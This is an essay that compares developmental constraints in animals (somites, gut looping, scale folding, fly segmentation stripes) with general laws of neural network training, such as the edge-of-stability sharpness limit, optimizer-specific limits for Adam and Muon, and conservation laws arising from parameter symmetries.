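Comparing distant lineages is most useful for showing that a limit is not universal. Richardson, Allen and colleagues (1998), in *Somite number and vertebrate evolution*, point out that some vertebrates have six trunk vertebrae and others have hundreds. The steady number in mammals therefore can't be due to a physical law that applies to all backbones. Embryos of these species already differ in their number of somites, the blocks of tissue that become vertebrae, so the difference arises when the embryo first divides its body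 into segments.

A pattern shared by several lineages is harder to interpret. Toe bones have the same narrow range of proportions in six major lineages, but all six inherited their toes from early four-limbed animals, so they may have inherited the constraint too. The spines of molluscs and brachiopods are better evidence for a physical cause because they probably evolved many times, though similar predators could have favoured them each time.

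A non-living model, such as the rubber tube and latex sheet that loop like a chick's gut, shows that a physical process can produce a form without genes, but not that the embryo uses that process. Differences in stickiness are enough to make cells in a dish sort themselves like oil and water. But Stuart Newman, who co-wrote the 1990 paper on generic mechanisms, accepts in *Physical Determinants in the Evolution of Development* (2012) that in embryos, tension from each cell's internal skeleton and active repulsion between cells often matter more than stickiness, and that liquids have nothing like either.

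Computer models raise another problem, because researchers can adjust them to fit the pattern being studied. To simulate the head scales of tortoises, Cooper and colleagues started with values of stiffness and growth close to those that fitted the Nile crocodile. These values worked for the sulcata tortoise, and the researchers then changed them by hand until the simulation resembled two other species. Folding could evidently produce all three patterns, but a model with eight adjustable parameters can reproduce many different patterns.

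Changing one physical quantity in a living embryo is a stronger test, especially if a law predicts the size of the effect. For example, halving the stiffness of the mesentery should make the gut's loops 26% longer, because their length varies with the inverse cube root of that stiffness. Few other explanations would predict that figure. But it is difficult to change only one thing. The EGF injections that made crocodile skin fold more also made it stiffer. When Santos-Durán and colleagues gave three embryos five injections instead of the usual three, only one survived. Even a clean result applies only to the species tested, and researchers have to compare species to find out whether others work the same way.

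Experiments on genes, cell division or timing can show what depends on the lineage. The most informative experiments give two lineages the same treatment, as Alberch and Gale did with colchicine, so any difference in the result must come from how each animal develops. Timing can matter as much. The signal that made the skin of chick feet fold on day 12 or 13 produced feathers on day 11. However, finding that a gene alters a form does not rule out a physical cause, because the gene may work by changing the stiffness or growth of a tissue.

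Researchers can also grow embryo-like structures from stem cells, without much of what normally surrounds an embryo. Cao and colleagues describe structures resembling an embryo's trunk that form somites and a neural tube, the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, without a notochord. Gilbert used the embryo's need for a notochord as an example of a phyletic constraint. These structures suggest that the tube can form without one, but that it then develops too much like the side nearest the animal's back. The constraint may therefore apply more to the pattern within the tube than to its formation. Selection still complicates the result, because the stem cells come from animals with a long evolutionary history, and structures that develop badly may stop growing early.

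### Source against scope

The cause of a constraint and the number of lineages it covers are separate matters, and four familiar cases fill all the combinations.

| Source | Wide scope | Narrow scope |
|---|---|---|
| Physics or geometry | Cells in a sheet average about six sides, in animals, plants and seaweeds | Compressed skin folds into head scales in crocodiles and tortoises |
| Inherited development | Differentiated cells do not normally divide in nearly all animals | The neck has seven vertebrae in nearly all mammals |

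The folding of skin has a physical cause, but lizards and snakes apparently do not form scales this way, according to Cooper and colleagues. The rule about differentiated cells has a lineage-specific cause, the way animal cells use their centrosomes, but it applies to nearly all animals. In both cases, the scope of the constraint suggests the wrong cause.

The table's placement of differentiated cells is debatable, because part of the damage that Galis attributes to extra centrosomes is mechanical. But only cells that use centrosomes to form their spindles can be damaged this way, so inherited development still seems the better description.

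Physical causes can have a narrow scope because they need particular materials. Newman (2011) makes this point in *The Developmental Specificity of Physical Mechanisms*, against the common objection that because physics is the same everywhere, only genes can make organisms differ. Clusters of cells respond to different physical effects depending on which molecules they contain, just as glass transmits light and stone scatters it. A lineage that inherits the molecules that make its tissue respond to an effect also inherits the effect.

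This is a good answer, but it creates a problem for defining a universal constraint as one that applies to every lineage meeting its conditions. Any constraint becomes universal if enough conditions are added. For example, the boundary of the neck should be hard to move in any embryo that sets it while the same signals are arranging the heart and nerves. That statement could be true of every possible lineage, even if only mammals meet the conditions.

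It is reasonable to call a constraint universal if something non-living could meet its conditions. Rubber and latex can meet the conditions for gut loops, and a stiff sheet on a slower-growing base can meet those for folded skin. Only an embryo with a particular set of interacting parts can meet the conditions for the mammalian neck. By this standard, the folding of crocodile skin is a universal constraint, although few lineages encounter it.

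### Forbidden forms and expected frequencies

Richardson and Chipman (2003), in *Developmental Constraints in a Comparative Framework*, found conceptual difficulties in the ideas of universal constraints and "forbidden" forms. One difficulty is that biologists can't establish that a form is impossible by failing to find it, and a single specimen would refute the claim. Even Galis, who argues for unusually strong constraints, calls them only near-absolute and found very few well-documented examples.

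Richardson and Chipman instead define a constraint by how often a particular change from the ancestral condition occurs, so the same change can be rare in one group and common in another. To detect a constraint, they compare the observed frequency of a change with the frequency expected from its distribution on the family tree and the selection acting on it. They tested this approach on the number of phalanges in reptiles, birds and mammals.

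Suppose, for illustration, that the history of related groups leads us to expect three changes in some group, and that changes occur independently. The chance of seeing none is then

e⁻³ ≈ 0.05,

so a complete absence would suggest a constraint. If we expected only one change, the chance of seeing none would be 37%, and the absence would mean very little. Small or young groups can therefore seem constrained when they have just not had enough time.

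This method suits lineage-specific constraints better than universal ones. It gets the expected frequency of a change from lineages in which the change can happen freely, and a universal constraint leaves no such lineages. For example, the six-sided average of cells follows from Euler's formula, and biologists did not learn it by counting exceptions.

Richardson and Chipman also distinguish constraints that limit which variants arise from those that limit which survive, though they accept that the distinction is not always clear. Physical constraints can be of either kind. No mutation can produce a large sheet of cells that average seven sides each if three walls meet at every corner. But a mutation might well produce legs too thin for an animal's weight, which would break. This limit on legs is universal, yet it acts through selection, as the limit on the mammalian neck does.

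### The missing expectation

A more basic objection concerns the word "bias". Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, points out that a bias is a difference between observation and expectation. The usual expectation, rarely stated, is that development lets form vary in every direction with equal probability, so that selection alone could determine how a lineage evolves. Salazar-Ciudad argues that no known kind of development could produce such variation, so it makes no sense to attribute its absence to a bias in development.

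His main example is a simulated sheet of cells. Cells along one edge release a signal, which grows weaker with distance. The others respond by contracting at the top, more strongly where there is more signal, so the sheet bends most near the edge. In simplified form, the curvature at a distance x from the edge is

κ(x) = K e^(−x/ℓ),

where K depends on how strongly the cells contract and ℓ on how far the signal spreads. Mutations that alter these strengths can make the whole sheet bend more or less, or make the bend more or less concentrated near the edge. No values of K and ℓ make the curvature increase away from the edge. For that, the cells would need a substantially different network of genes, which would take many rare mutations.

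Salazar-Ciudad suggests describing development by its "variational properties", the set of forms that a mechanism produces when mutations change the strengths of its interactions. This affects how one reads an experiment in which researchers bred some butterflies for a larger front eyespot and a smaller rear one on the forewing, and others for the reverse. Both attempts worked, and the researchers concluded that development did not constrain the eyespots. Salazar-Ciudad replies that development also helps explain why the eyespots could change in those directions.

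Salazar-Ciudad prefers Raup's approach to shells. Raup started from a model of how shells grow, then asked why some of the forms it predicted were missing. This is a better starting point than assuming equal variation in every direction, but it is only as good as the model, and Raup assumed that W, D and T could vary independently. Salazar-Ciudad acknowledges that biologists do not yet understand development well enough to predict most variation this way.

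The objection is strong against claims about how much of a morphospace development has made inaccessible, because the size of the empty region depends on the chosen axes. It is weaker against comparisons between lineages. We can say that frogs lose inner toes and salamanders lose outer ones without imagining a limb that varies equally in all directions. The distinction between universal and lineage-specific constraints can also be kept as a comparison, if we ask which differences in development or in the material change the set of forms that appear.

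### Physics first, genes later

Newman has proposed a history that connects the two kinds of constraint, in which a form could begin as a consequence of physics and end up fixed in a lineage's development. When single-celled organisms first formed clusters, physical effects that had mattered little for separate cells began to shape the whole mass. Layers, cavities and segments resulted because such material readily takes those forms. Genes that evolved later made these forms more reliable and could eventually produce them by other means.

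The units of this theory are "dynamical patterning modules", each consisting of certain molecules and the physical effect they bring into play in a group of cells. Some of the main modules are listed below.

| Molecules | Physical effect | Result in the tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Cadherins and other surface proteins | Adhesion | Cells form a cluster |
| Surface proteins that differ in stickiness | Separation, as of oil and water | Cells sort into layers |
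| Notch pathway | Each cell inhibits its neighbours | Different cell types exist side by side |
| Wnt proteins | Cells acquire a top and bottom, or a direction within the sheet | Cavities form, or the body lengthens |
| Secreted signals such as BMP | Diffusion | Cells respond according to their distance from the source |
| Molecules whose levels rise and fall | Oscillators fall into step | Large areas of tissue act together |

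Many of these molecules are older than animals. Cadherin genes are found in some species of choanoflagellates, the closest single-celled relatives of animals. Newman also notes that animals without some of the molecules have simpler bodies. *Trichoplax*, a tiny flat animal with three layers of cells, has no pattern within the layers, and it lacks the Notch pathway and some of the molecules that give cells a direction. Nearly all animal body plans appeared in two periods of about 20 million years each, which would be less surprising if physics supplied the basic forms.

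This evidence is suggestive, but the link between missing genes and simple bodies would also exist if genes had built up animal form gradually. Newman's account differs in the order of events. If it is right, some forms should have stayed much the same while the mechanism that produces them changed from generic to more specialized.

### The stripes of the fly embryo

A fruit fly embryo lays down its segment pattern in about three hours. Towards the end of that time, the protein Even-skipped appears in seven evenly spaced stripes, which look like a textbook case of reaction–diffusion. *Odd-paired controls frequency doubling in Drosophila segmentation* recounts that early models explained the stripes this way, with a mechanism that repeatedly divided the embryo into finer stripes.

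The gene has separate enhancers for different stripes. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that turns a gene on when the right proteins bind to it. One produces stripe 2, another produces stripes 3 and 7, and another produces stripes 4 and 6. *Sepsid even-skipped Enhancers Are Functionally Conserved in Drosophila* tested these enhancers from sepsids, a different family of flies, by attaching them to marker genes in fruit fly embryos. The sepsid enhancers produced almost the same stripes as the fruit fly's own, although their DNA sequences were very different. A wave-like chemical pattern could not work like this, because its stripes depend on one another and no piece of DNA corresponds to stripe 2.

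In the standard account of stripe 2, given in *Transcriptional enhancers and their communication with gene promoters*, Bicoid and Hunchback activate the gene in the front part of the embryo. Giant represses it on one side of the stripe and Krüppel on the other, which leaves a band two or three cells wide. Vincent, Staller and colleagues (2018) revised Hunchback's role in *Hunchback is counter-repressed to regulate even-skipped stripe 2 expression*. They found that Hunchback does not activate the gene directly and would repress it if nearby DNA in the enhancer did not prevent this.

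The switches are not completely separate either. *Unified bursting strategies in ectopic and endogenous even-skipped expression patterns* reports that a dim stripe 1 still appeared after researchers deleted its enhancer. *Dynamic patterning by the Drosophila pair-rule network* (Clark, 2017) describes related genes whose first stripes are uneven or incomplete until other striped genes correct them, so interactions within the network supply some of the regularity. But the even spacing of the Even-skipped stripes comes largely from individual instructions, so their appearance is poor evidence of how they form.

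Newman accepts this. He describes the stripes as partly self-organizing, but borrows the word "inelegantly" for the way the embryo makes them. He argues that an ancestor formed segments by a more generic process, which was later embellished as selection favoured genes that made the same pattern more dependably. Without evidence about how the fly's ancestors formed segments, the theory could fit any mechanism, since a generic one would support it and a specialized one would count as an embellishment.

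*Patterning with clocks and genetic cascades* (Diaz-Cuadros, Pourquié and El-Sherif, 2021) compares the fly with the flour beetle *Tribolium*, which forms most of its segments one after another as the embryo grows. In the beetle, Even-skipped and two related genes switch on and off in repeated waves that travel forward from the rear, and each cycle sets out two segments. Vertebrates also use a clock to form their somites, one per cycle. Biologists think the beetle's sequential method is ancestral in insects and arthropods generally. According to Clark, the fly's method of forming nearly all its segments at once evolved from the sequential method several times independently.

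The order of events therefore fits Newman's account, with oscillation first and separate switches for the stripes later. It is less clear whether the beetle's clock counts as generic. Non-living chemicals can oscillate and synchronize, but this clock also depends on specific genes interacting in a specific way, and the vertebrate clock uses a largely different set of genes.

The two methods may also be more alike than they look. In the fly, the stripes shift slightly towards the head after they appear, much as the beetle's waves do. Clark built a logical model of the fly's network, with each gene either on or off, and it reproduced the real pattern only when the signals that position the stripes also moved. A slightly modified version could form segments either all at once or in sequence, depending only on its starting conditions. An ancestor could therefore have switched methods without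 evolving a new network. This supports Newman's idea that a form can persist while its mechanism changes, but it concerns a change among insects, long after the first animals had acquired their basic forms.

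## What the loss surface imposes on a network trained by gradients

A fly and a beetle form similar rows of segments through different developmental processes. Similarly, two optimizers can reach an equally low loss by different paths through weight space. Researchers can compare these paths exactly because they control the whole training setup and can record every weight at every step.

### How far the comparison with biology holds

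*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, to biology, and "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training proceeds, to physics. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review for physicists, draws a related distinction by covering universal aspects of deep learning first and then the effects of architecture, initial weights, optimizer and learning rate.

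In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) drew an earlier parallel, with evolution. They treat published algorithms as a population in which new papers inherit traits from older ones and some traits spread while others disappear. They define development as everything that turns an algorithm's written description into a finished model, including training. A constraint arises when the parts of an algorithm have to fit together, so that changing one ruins the whole. A "deconstraint" is a process that automatically adjusts the other parts when one changes. Blood vessels, for example, grow in response to signals from tissue that needs oxygen, so a mutation that enlarges a muscle need not also specify new vessels. Similarly, training readjusts a network's weights when a researcher changes its design.

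This parallel is useful for lineage-specific constraints, such as properties that networks share because engineers copied their designs. It is less useful for universal constraints, because it mainly concerns how algorithms change from one paper to the next.

A more serious weakness of the comparison with physics is that a loss surface does not exist until someone has chosen an architecture, a dataset and an objective, whereas oxygen diffused through water before there were any animals. Two networks with different architectures don't have the same list of weights. Networks in general therefore share only generic features of loss surfaces, such as a slope and a curvature at almost every point, or a loss that stays the same under certain changes to the weights.

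It was reasonable to call a constraint on organisms universal if something non-living could also meet its conditions. The equivalent test for networks is whether the same law would hold when gradient descent minimizes a function that is not a neural network.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network with two layers has one weight in each. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, so its output is ab times the input. Suppose that there is one training example, with an input of 1 and a desired output of 1. The loss is then

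L = ½(ab − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so the minima form a curve that includes (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). All these pairs of weights compute the same function, but they differ in sharpness. At a minimum, the Hessian has one eigenvalue of zero, for movement along the curve, and another of

S = a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2.

The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). No minimum has a sharpness below 2.

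Where training ends on this curve depends on the optimizer. Let e = ab − 1 be the error. The gradient is eb for the weight a and ea for the weight b. If the steps of gradient descent become extremely small, the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow:

da/dt = −eb and db/dt = −ea.

Along this path, a² − b² is constant because its rate of change is −2eab + 2eab = 0. Its value is 3.99 if the path starts at a = 2 and b = 0.1. The only minimum with positive weights and the same value of a² − b² is near (2.06, 0.49), where the sharpness is 4.46.

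Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) use it in *Transformative or Conservative?* as a simplified form of Adam, without the running averages. From the same start, both weights rise at the same rate, so a − b stays at 1.9. Training ends near (2.33, 0.43), where the sharpness is 5.61.

Sign descent does not always find sharper minima than gradient flow. If training starts at (3, 1), where the product is too large, gradient flow ends at a sharpness of 8.25 and sign descent at 6.

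Unlike gradient flow, gradient descent takes steps of finite size η. Close to a minimum, each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by 1 − ηS, where S is the sharpness. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the sharpness must be below 2/η. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, and gradient descent ends very near the endpoint of gradient flow. With η = 0.5 the limit is 4, and the minimum that gradient flow reaches is too sharp. The table below shows the first five steps with η = 0.5, and its last column gives the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from each point.

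| Step | a | b | Loss | a² − b² | Sharpness of that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.320 | 3.99 | 4.46 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 0.90 | 0.349 | 3.35 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.05 | 0.424 | 2.77 | 3.41 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.81 | 0.069 | 2.18 | 2.96 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 0.50 | 0.027 | 2.10 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.003 | 2.08 | 2.88 |

The weights overshoot the curve and swing back, and the loss rises for two steps. Each swing brings the weights closer in size, which moves them towards a flatter part of the curve. They settle near (1.57, 0.64), where the sharpness is 2.88.

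If the learning rate η is greater than 1, the sharpness limit 2/η is below 2, and every minimum is sharper than that. Gradient descent then can't converge to any of them unless a step happens to land exactly on one.

The limit 2/η meets the test for a universal constraint because it applies to any function with a well-defined curvature at its minimum. The lowest possible sharpness fails the test because it depends on the data. For example, a desired output of 3 would raise it from 2 to 6 and lower the largest usable step from 1 to 1/3.

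### The edge of stability

A large network also has to avoid overshooting, but its sharpness can change a great deal during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness of networks during full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training examples. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it nearly always rose, a tendency they named progressive sharpening. Once it reached 2/η, it stayed at or just above that value, a regime they called the edge of stability.

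One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness rose and levelled off at 200. In another run, they trained until the sharpness had reached its limit and then, at step 6,000, cut the step size by a third, from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300. This is good evidence that the step size was limiting the sharpness, because they changed nothing else.

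At the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from one step to the next but falls over longer periods. This is surprising, because on a surface of constant curvature the weights would diverge. If the sharpness is 250 and η is 0.01, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, so an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4.

Engineers could avoid the edge by taking very small steps, but training would be impractically slow. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the sharpness of VGG, a standard image-recognition network, would rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along gradient flow. Gradient descent would have needed at least 16,622 steps to stay below the limit throughout, whereas it finished in 329 at the edge of stability.

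The same behaviour appeared in networks with several kinds of layers and activation functions, and in a small transformer, the architecture used for language models. It also appeared in deep linear networks, which have no activation function.

Progressive sharpening was weaker in very wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability the network gives to the right answer, sharpness usually dropped at the end of training. When each step used a small batch of examples, sharpness did not always settle at a fixed value, and smaller batches generally kept it lower.

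The two-weight network reproduces the overshooting but not the long plateau. In the run with η = 0.5, it ended at a sharpness of 2.88, well below the limit of 2/η = 4. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that such simple models often end further below the limit than real networks do. A real network stays close to the limit because its sharpness keeps tending to rise.

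### Why training does not diverge

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the sharpness stops at the limit, building on an analysis that Damian and others published in 2023. Suppose that the weights swing back and forth across a ravine. Let w̄ be their average position, u the direction across the ravine, and x their displacement in that direction. The gradient at the actual position is then approximately

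∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest.

The first term is the slope at the average position. The second pushes the weights back across the ravine, and it cancels out over time because x is positive about as often as it is negative. The last term does not cancel, because x² is positive on both sides. Since each step goes against the gradient, this term moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and its effect grows with the size of the swings.

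The result is a negative feedback loop. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the swings grow, which lowers the sharpness. Once it falls below 2/η, the swings shrink and the sharpness can rise again.

Averaged over the swings, the weights follow the path

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average of x². Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness constant:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖².

The numerator measures how fast the sharpness would rise without any swings. A stronger tendency to rise therefore produces larger swings, which cancel the rise. Cohen and colleagues call the averaged path a central flow. They also derive a version for the more common case of several steep directions at once.

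These equations were derived informally, but they predict actual training well. In a test on an image-recognition transformer, the central flow stayed close to the real path of the weights, while gradient flow matched that path only until the sharpness reached 2/η and then moved steadily away from it. The calculated σ² also matched the measured size of the swings, which is convincing because nobody adjusted σ² to fit the measurements.

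The feedback would work on many functions that are not neural networks, because it only requires the curvature to vary from place to place, so that a flatter region is within reach. The formula for σ² assumes that the sharpness tends to rise, and Cohen and colleagues state that this progressive sharpening remains unexplained. The limit and the feedback therefore follow from calculus, but progressive sharpening, which brings networks to the limit, is so far an observation about networks.

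### Momentum and Adam

The limit depends on the optimizer. Many optimizers use momentum, which adds part of the previous movement to each step. With momentum β, the limit for the most common version is (2 + 2β)/η, and in the 2021 experiments the sharpness levelled off there. For η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the limit is 380, compared with 200 without momentum.

Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If a direction has a curvature of 1,000 and Adam divides the steps in it by 10, the direction behaves as if its curvature were 100. The relevant quantity is therefore the preconditioned sharpness, the largest curvature after this division. If the divisors were fixed, the limit would be

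(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η),

where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. For the usual value of 0.9, this is 38/η.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that this formula applies to Adam even though Adam's divisors change at every step. In full-batch training on several image-recognition networks, the preconditioned sharpness rose to about 38/η and levelled off. They then trained one network with each of eight optimizers of this family, and the preconditioned sharpness settled at or just above each optimizer's own limit. The main exception was training with extremely small steps, where it sometimes levelled off below the limit.

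Adam has a similar limit, but it affects the weights differently. Gradient descent can get back below 2/η only by moving somewhere flatter. With Adam, the swings produce large gradients, which increase the divisors and so reduce the preconditioned sharpness even if the weights stay where they are. The ordinary sharpness can then continue to rise, and in these experiments it usually did. Among runs that took equally long, Adam ended at much sharper points than gradient descent with momentum.

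At larger step sizes, Adam's weights moved to flatter regions too, so its final sharpness was lower. A researcher who measured only the ordinary sharpness might wrongly conclude that Adam has no edge of stability, because Adam's edge appears in a different quantity.

The preconditioned sharpness was lower with smaller batches. In an image-recognition network trained at three batch sizes, it almost reached the limit of 38/η with the largest batch and was further below it with each smaller one. In a translation model, the researchers gradually raised the step size over the first 40,000 steps, which steadily lowered the limit. The preconditioned sharpness fell too, staying close to the limit with batches of 10,240 and visibly below it with batches of 1,024.

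### One limit for many optimizers

Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, show that these different limits can be versions of one rule. An optimizer can be described by how it measures the length of a step. Gradient descent uses ordinary distance. A form of sign descent uses the largest change in any single weight, so moving a thousand weights by 0.01 counts as no longer than moving one. For any such measure of length, the change in loss over one step is

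ΔL = −η(1 − ηD/2)‖∇L‖²,

where D is the average curvature along the step, and both D and the size of the gradient depend on the measure of length. The loss falls if D is below 2/η and rises if D is above it.

Part of the edge of stability is therefore true almost by definition, as Islamov and colleagues themselves point out. If the loss at first falls steadily and later goes up and down, D must have risen to 2/η and must then vary around it.

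The experiments measured a different quantity, the generalized sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction for a step of length 1. It could in principle be far above the average curvature along the steps the optimizer takes. In full-batch tests on several kinds of network, the generalized sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near or slightly above it. In the test that used the form of sign descent on all of CIFAR-10, it settled near 2/η while the ordinary sharpness stayed well below that value. For some measures of length, nobody can compute the generalized sharpness exactly, so the experiments used the largest value found by searching from many random starting points, which can be an underestimate.

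In the two-weight network, the same rule gives this form of sign descent a different step-size limit from gradient descent, even though the loss surface is the same. The generalized sharpness at a minimum is (a + b)² for sign descent, which is never less than 4, so training cannot settle with a step size above 1/2, whereas the limit for gradient descent is 1.

### Muon

Muon is a harder case because it changes the direction of each step more thoroughly. The gradient of a layer is a matrix, and a matrix can stretch by different amounts in different directions. Muon keeps these directions but makes the stretches equal. If a gradient has stretches of 100 and 1, gradient descent moves the weights almost entirely along the first direction, whereas Muon moves them equally along both. In the two-weight network, each layer is a one-by-one matrix, so Muon without momentum is the same as sign descent.

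In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 22 million to 1 billion weights using Muon without momentum, to find out which signs of the edge of stability survive. For gradient descent on a surface with one weight and constant curvature, three things happen together when the sharpness is exactly 2/η: a step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly reverses that step, and errors neither grow nor shrink.

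With Muon these come apart. The generalized sharpness still levelled off near 2/η in the runs they measured. The point at which an average step leaves the loss unchanged was different, because it depends on the batch. It occurs when the curvature along the steps equals

2ρ/η,

where ρ is the share of the possible downhill progress that remains when Muon computes its direction from a batch. If a small batch preserves only a fifth of that progress, this boundary is a fifth as high. In the models with 130 million weights, the curvature along the steps reached this boundary before the generalized sharpness came near 2/η.

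Each step pointed partly back against the previous one but was far from an exact reversal. In smaller test networks, larger batches brought successive steps closer to reversing. Chen and colleagues also prove that successive steps can point in similar or opposite directions even when the curvature along the step is the same, so curvature alone does not determine how the weights move.

*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. Čović and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on a small part of CIFAR-10, using full batches and Muon with momentum. The network's preconditioned sharpness rose well above the limit of (2 + 2μ)/η, where μ is the momentum, yet training did not diverge. They suggest that Muon's steps are poorly aligned with the steepest directions, though they did not test this.

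The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Čović and colleagues used the preconditioned sharpness, which works well for Adam, while Chen and colleagues used the generalized sharpness, which accounts for how steps are measured in Muon. Chen and colleagues also left out momentum, which Muon normally uses. Muon plausibly has a limit of the same general kind, but its exact value with momentum is an open question.

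Chen and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 on how common the edge is in language models. One found similar behaviour in models of up to 7 billion weights trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The other found signs of the edge in many, but not all, settings of Adam and of gradient descent with small batches.

### Quantities that training conserves

The two-weight network also illustrates a different sort of law. Gradient flow kept a² − b² constant because of a symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same. Multiplying a by 2 and dividing b by 2 changes neither the product ab nor the loss. The loss surface is therefore level in the direction of that change, so the gradient has no component in that direction and gradient flow never moves the weights that way.

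Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, worked out what three common symmetries conserve.

| Part of the network | Change that leaves the output the same | Quantity that gradient flow conserves |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | Add the same number to every score | The sum of the weights that the change shifts |
| Batch normalization, which rescales a unit's input to a standard spread | Multiply the incoming weights by a constant | The sum of their squares |
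| ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero | Multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by it | The sum of squares of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights |

These laws resemble the ones Noether's theorem gives in physics, where each continuous symmetry of a mechanical system yields a conserved quantity. Energy, for example, is conserved because the laws of motion do not change over time. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that for networks, every independent conservation law comes with a symmetry, but some symmetries have no corresponding conservation law.

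A linear network with two layers, each a two-by-two matrix, for example, has four independent symmetries but only three conservation laws. The remaining symmetry rotates both matrices together. A symmetry gives a conservation law only if the directions in which it moves the weights, leaving the loss unchanged, all point straight uphill on some other function, which is then the conserved quantity. A rotation moves the weights in circles, and no function can rise all the way round a circle back to its starting point.

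The architecture determines the number of conservation laws. A two-layer linear network with 100 hidden units normally has 5,050 independent laws, according to the formula in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026). Putting a ReLU in each hidden unit reduces the number to 100, one for each unit.

A network would conserve the same quantities whether it learned from photographs or random noise, because the symmetries belong to the architecture. The initial weights set the values of those quantities, so under gradient flow, two runs that differ only in their random seed would usually have different values throughout training.

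Larger architectures also have conservation laws. Many networks use skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Marcotte and colleagues found that a block has the same laws with or without its skip connection. They also described all the laws of a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words. However, in image-recognition networks with skip connections, they found no law for two neighbouring layers in different blocks.

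### What breaks the conservation laws

Gradient flow is an idealization, and most features of real training break its laws. For the two-weight network, it is easy to calculate the effect of a finite step. If one substitutes the new weights into a² − b², the result is

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (a² − b²).

With η = 0.1 and the initial error of −0.8, the first step reduces the quantity by 0.64%. The quantity falls from 3.99 to 3.95 over the whole run, so the law is nearly exact. With η = 0.5, the first step reduces it by 16%, and it ends at 2.07. Marcotte and colleagues prove a similar result for training with random batches. Under suitable assumptions, their bound on the law's error is proportional to the square of the step size.

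At the edge of stability, this loss has a definite direction. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis applied the central flow to the two-weight network and found that the swings always bring a² − b² closer to zero. When the swings stop, the quantity stays at whatever value it has reached. If the desired output is y, a stable endpoint requires

|a² − b²| ≤ 2√(1/η² − y²).

For η = 0.5 and y = 1, the bound is 3.46. During the run, a² − b² had to fall from 3.99 to below that bound, and it ended well below it. Large steps therefore erase some of the information about the initial weights that gradient flow would have preserved.

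Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, breaks the laws in a predictable way. If it shrinks each weight at a rate λ, a² − b² decays as e^(−2λt) under an otherwise perfect gradient flow. Marcotte and colleagues prove that similar formulas hold for other networks. Fewer laws usually hold with momentum, and those that remain depend on time and on how fast the weights are moving.

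Kunin and colleagues modeled training more realistically by including weight decay, momentum, random batches and finite steps. In this model the quantities are no longer conserved, but the symmetries can still be used to derive equations for how those quantities change. The equations matched measurements from a 16-layer VGG network trained on a set of small photographs.

Changing the optimizer can remove the conservation laws. Sign descent conserves a − b in the two-weight network, even with finite steps, as long as both weights stay positive. But this depends on each layer having a single weight. Marcotte and colleagues looked for conservation laws of sign descent in larger two-layer linear networks and in attention layers and found none. The loss surface still has its symmetries, and the gradient is perpendicular to the directions in which they leave the loss unchanged. But sign descent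 replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign, so its steps can move partly along those directions.

### Shared laws and local constants

In each of these cases, a general rule needs numbers or conditions that come from the particular training setup.

| Shared part | What the setup supplies |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness is above 2/η | The step size η, and the sharpness of the available minima |
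| Swings across a ravine push the weights towards lower sharpness | How strongly the sharpness tends to rise, which sets the size of the swings |
| Many optimizers have a similar limit, once one measures sharpness to suit their steps | The measure of length, the momentum and the batch size |
| Gradient flow never moves the weights along a symmetry of the loss | The symmetries, from the architecture, and the conserved values, from the initial weights |

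The gut loops of birds and mammals have the same structure: one mechanical law applies to all of them, while stiffness and thickness differ between species. All the shared parts in the table meet the test for a universal constraint, although the evidence for the limits of other optimizers is partly experimental. Each shared part would also apply to suitable functions that are not neural networks.

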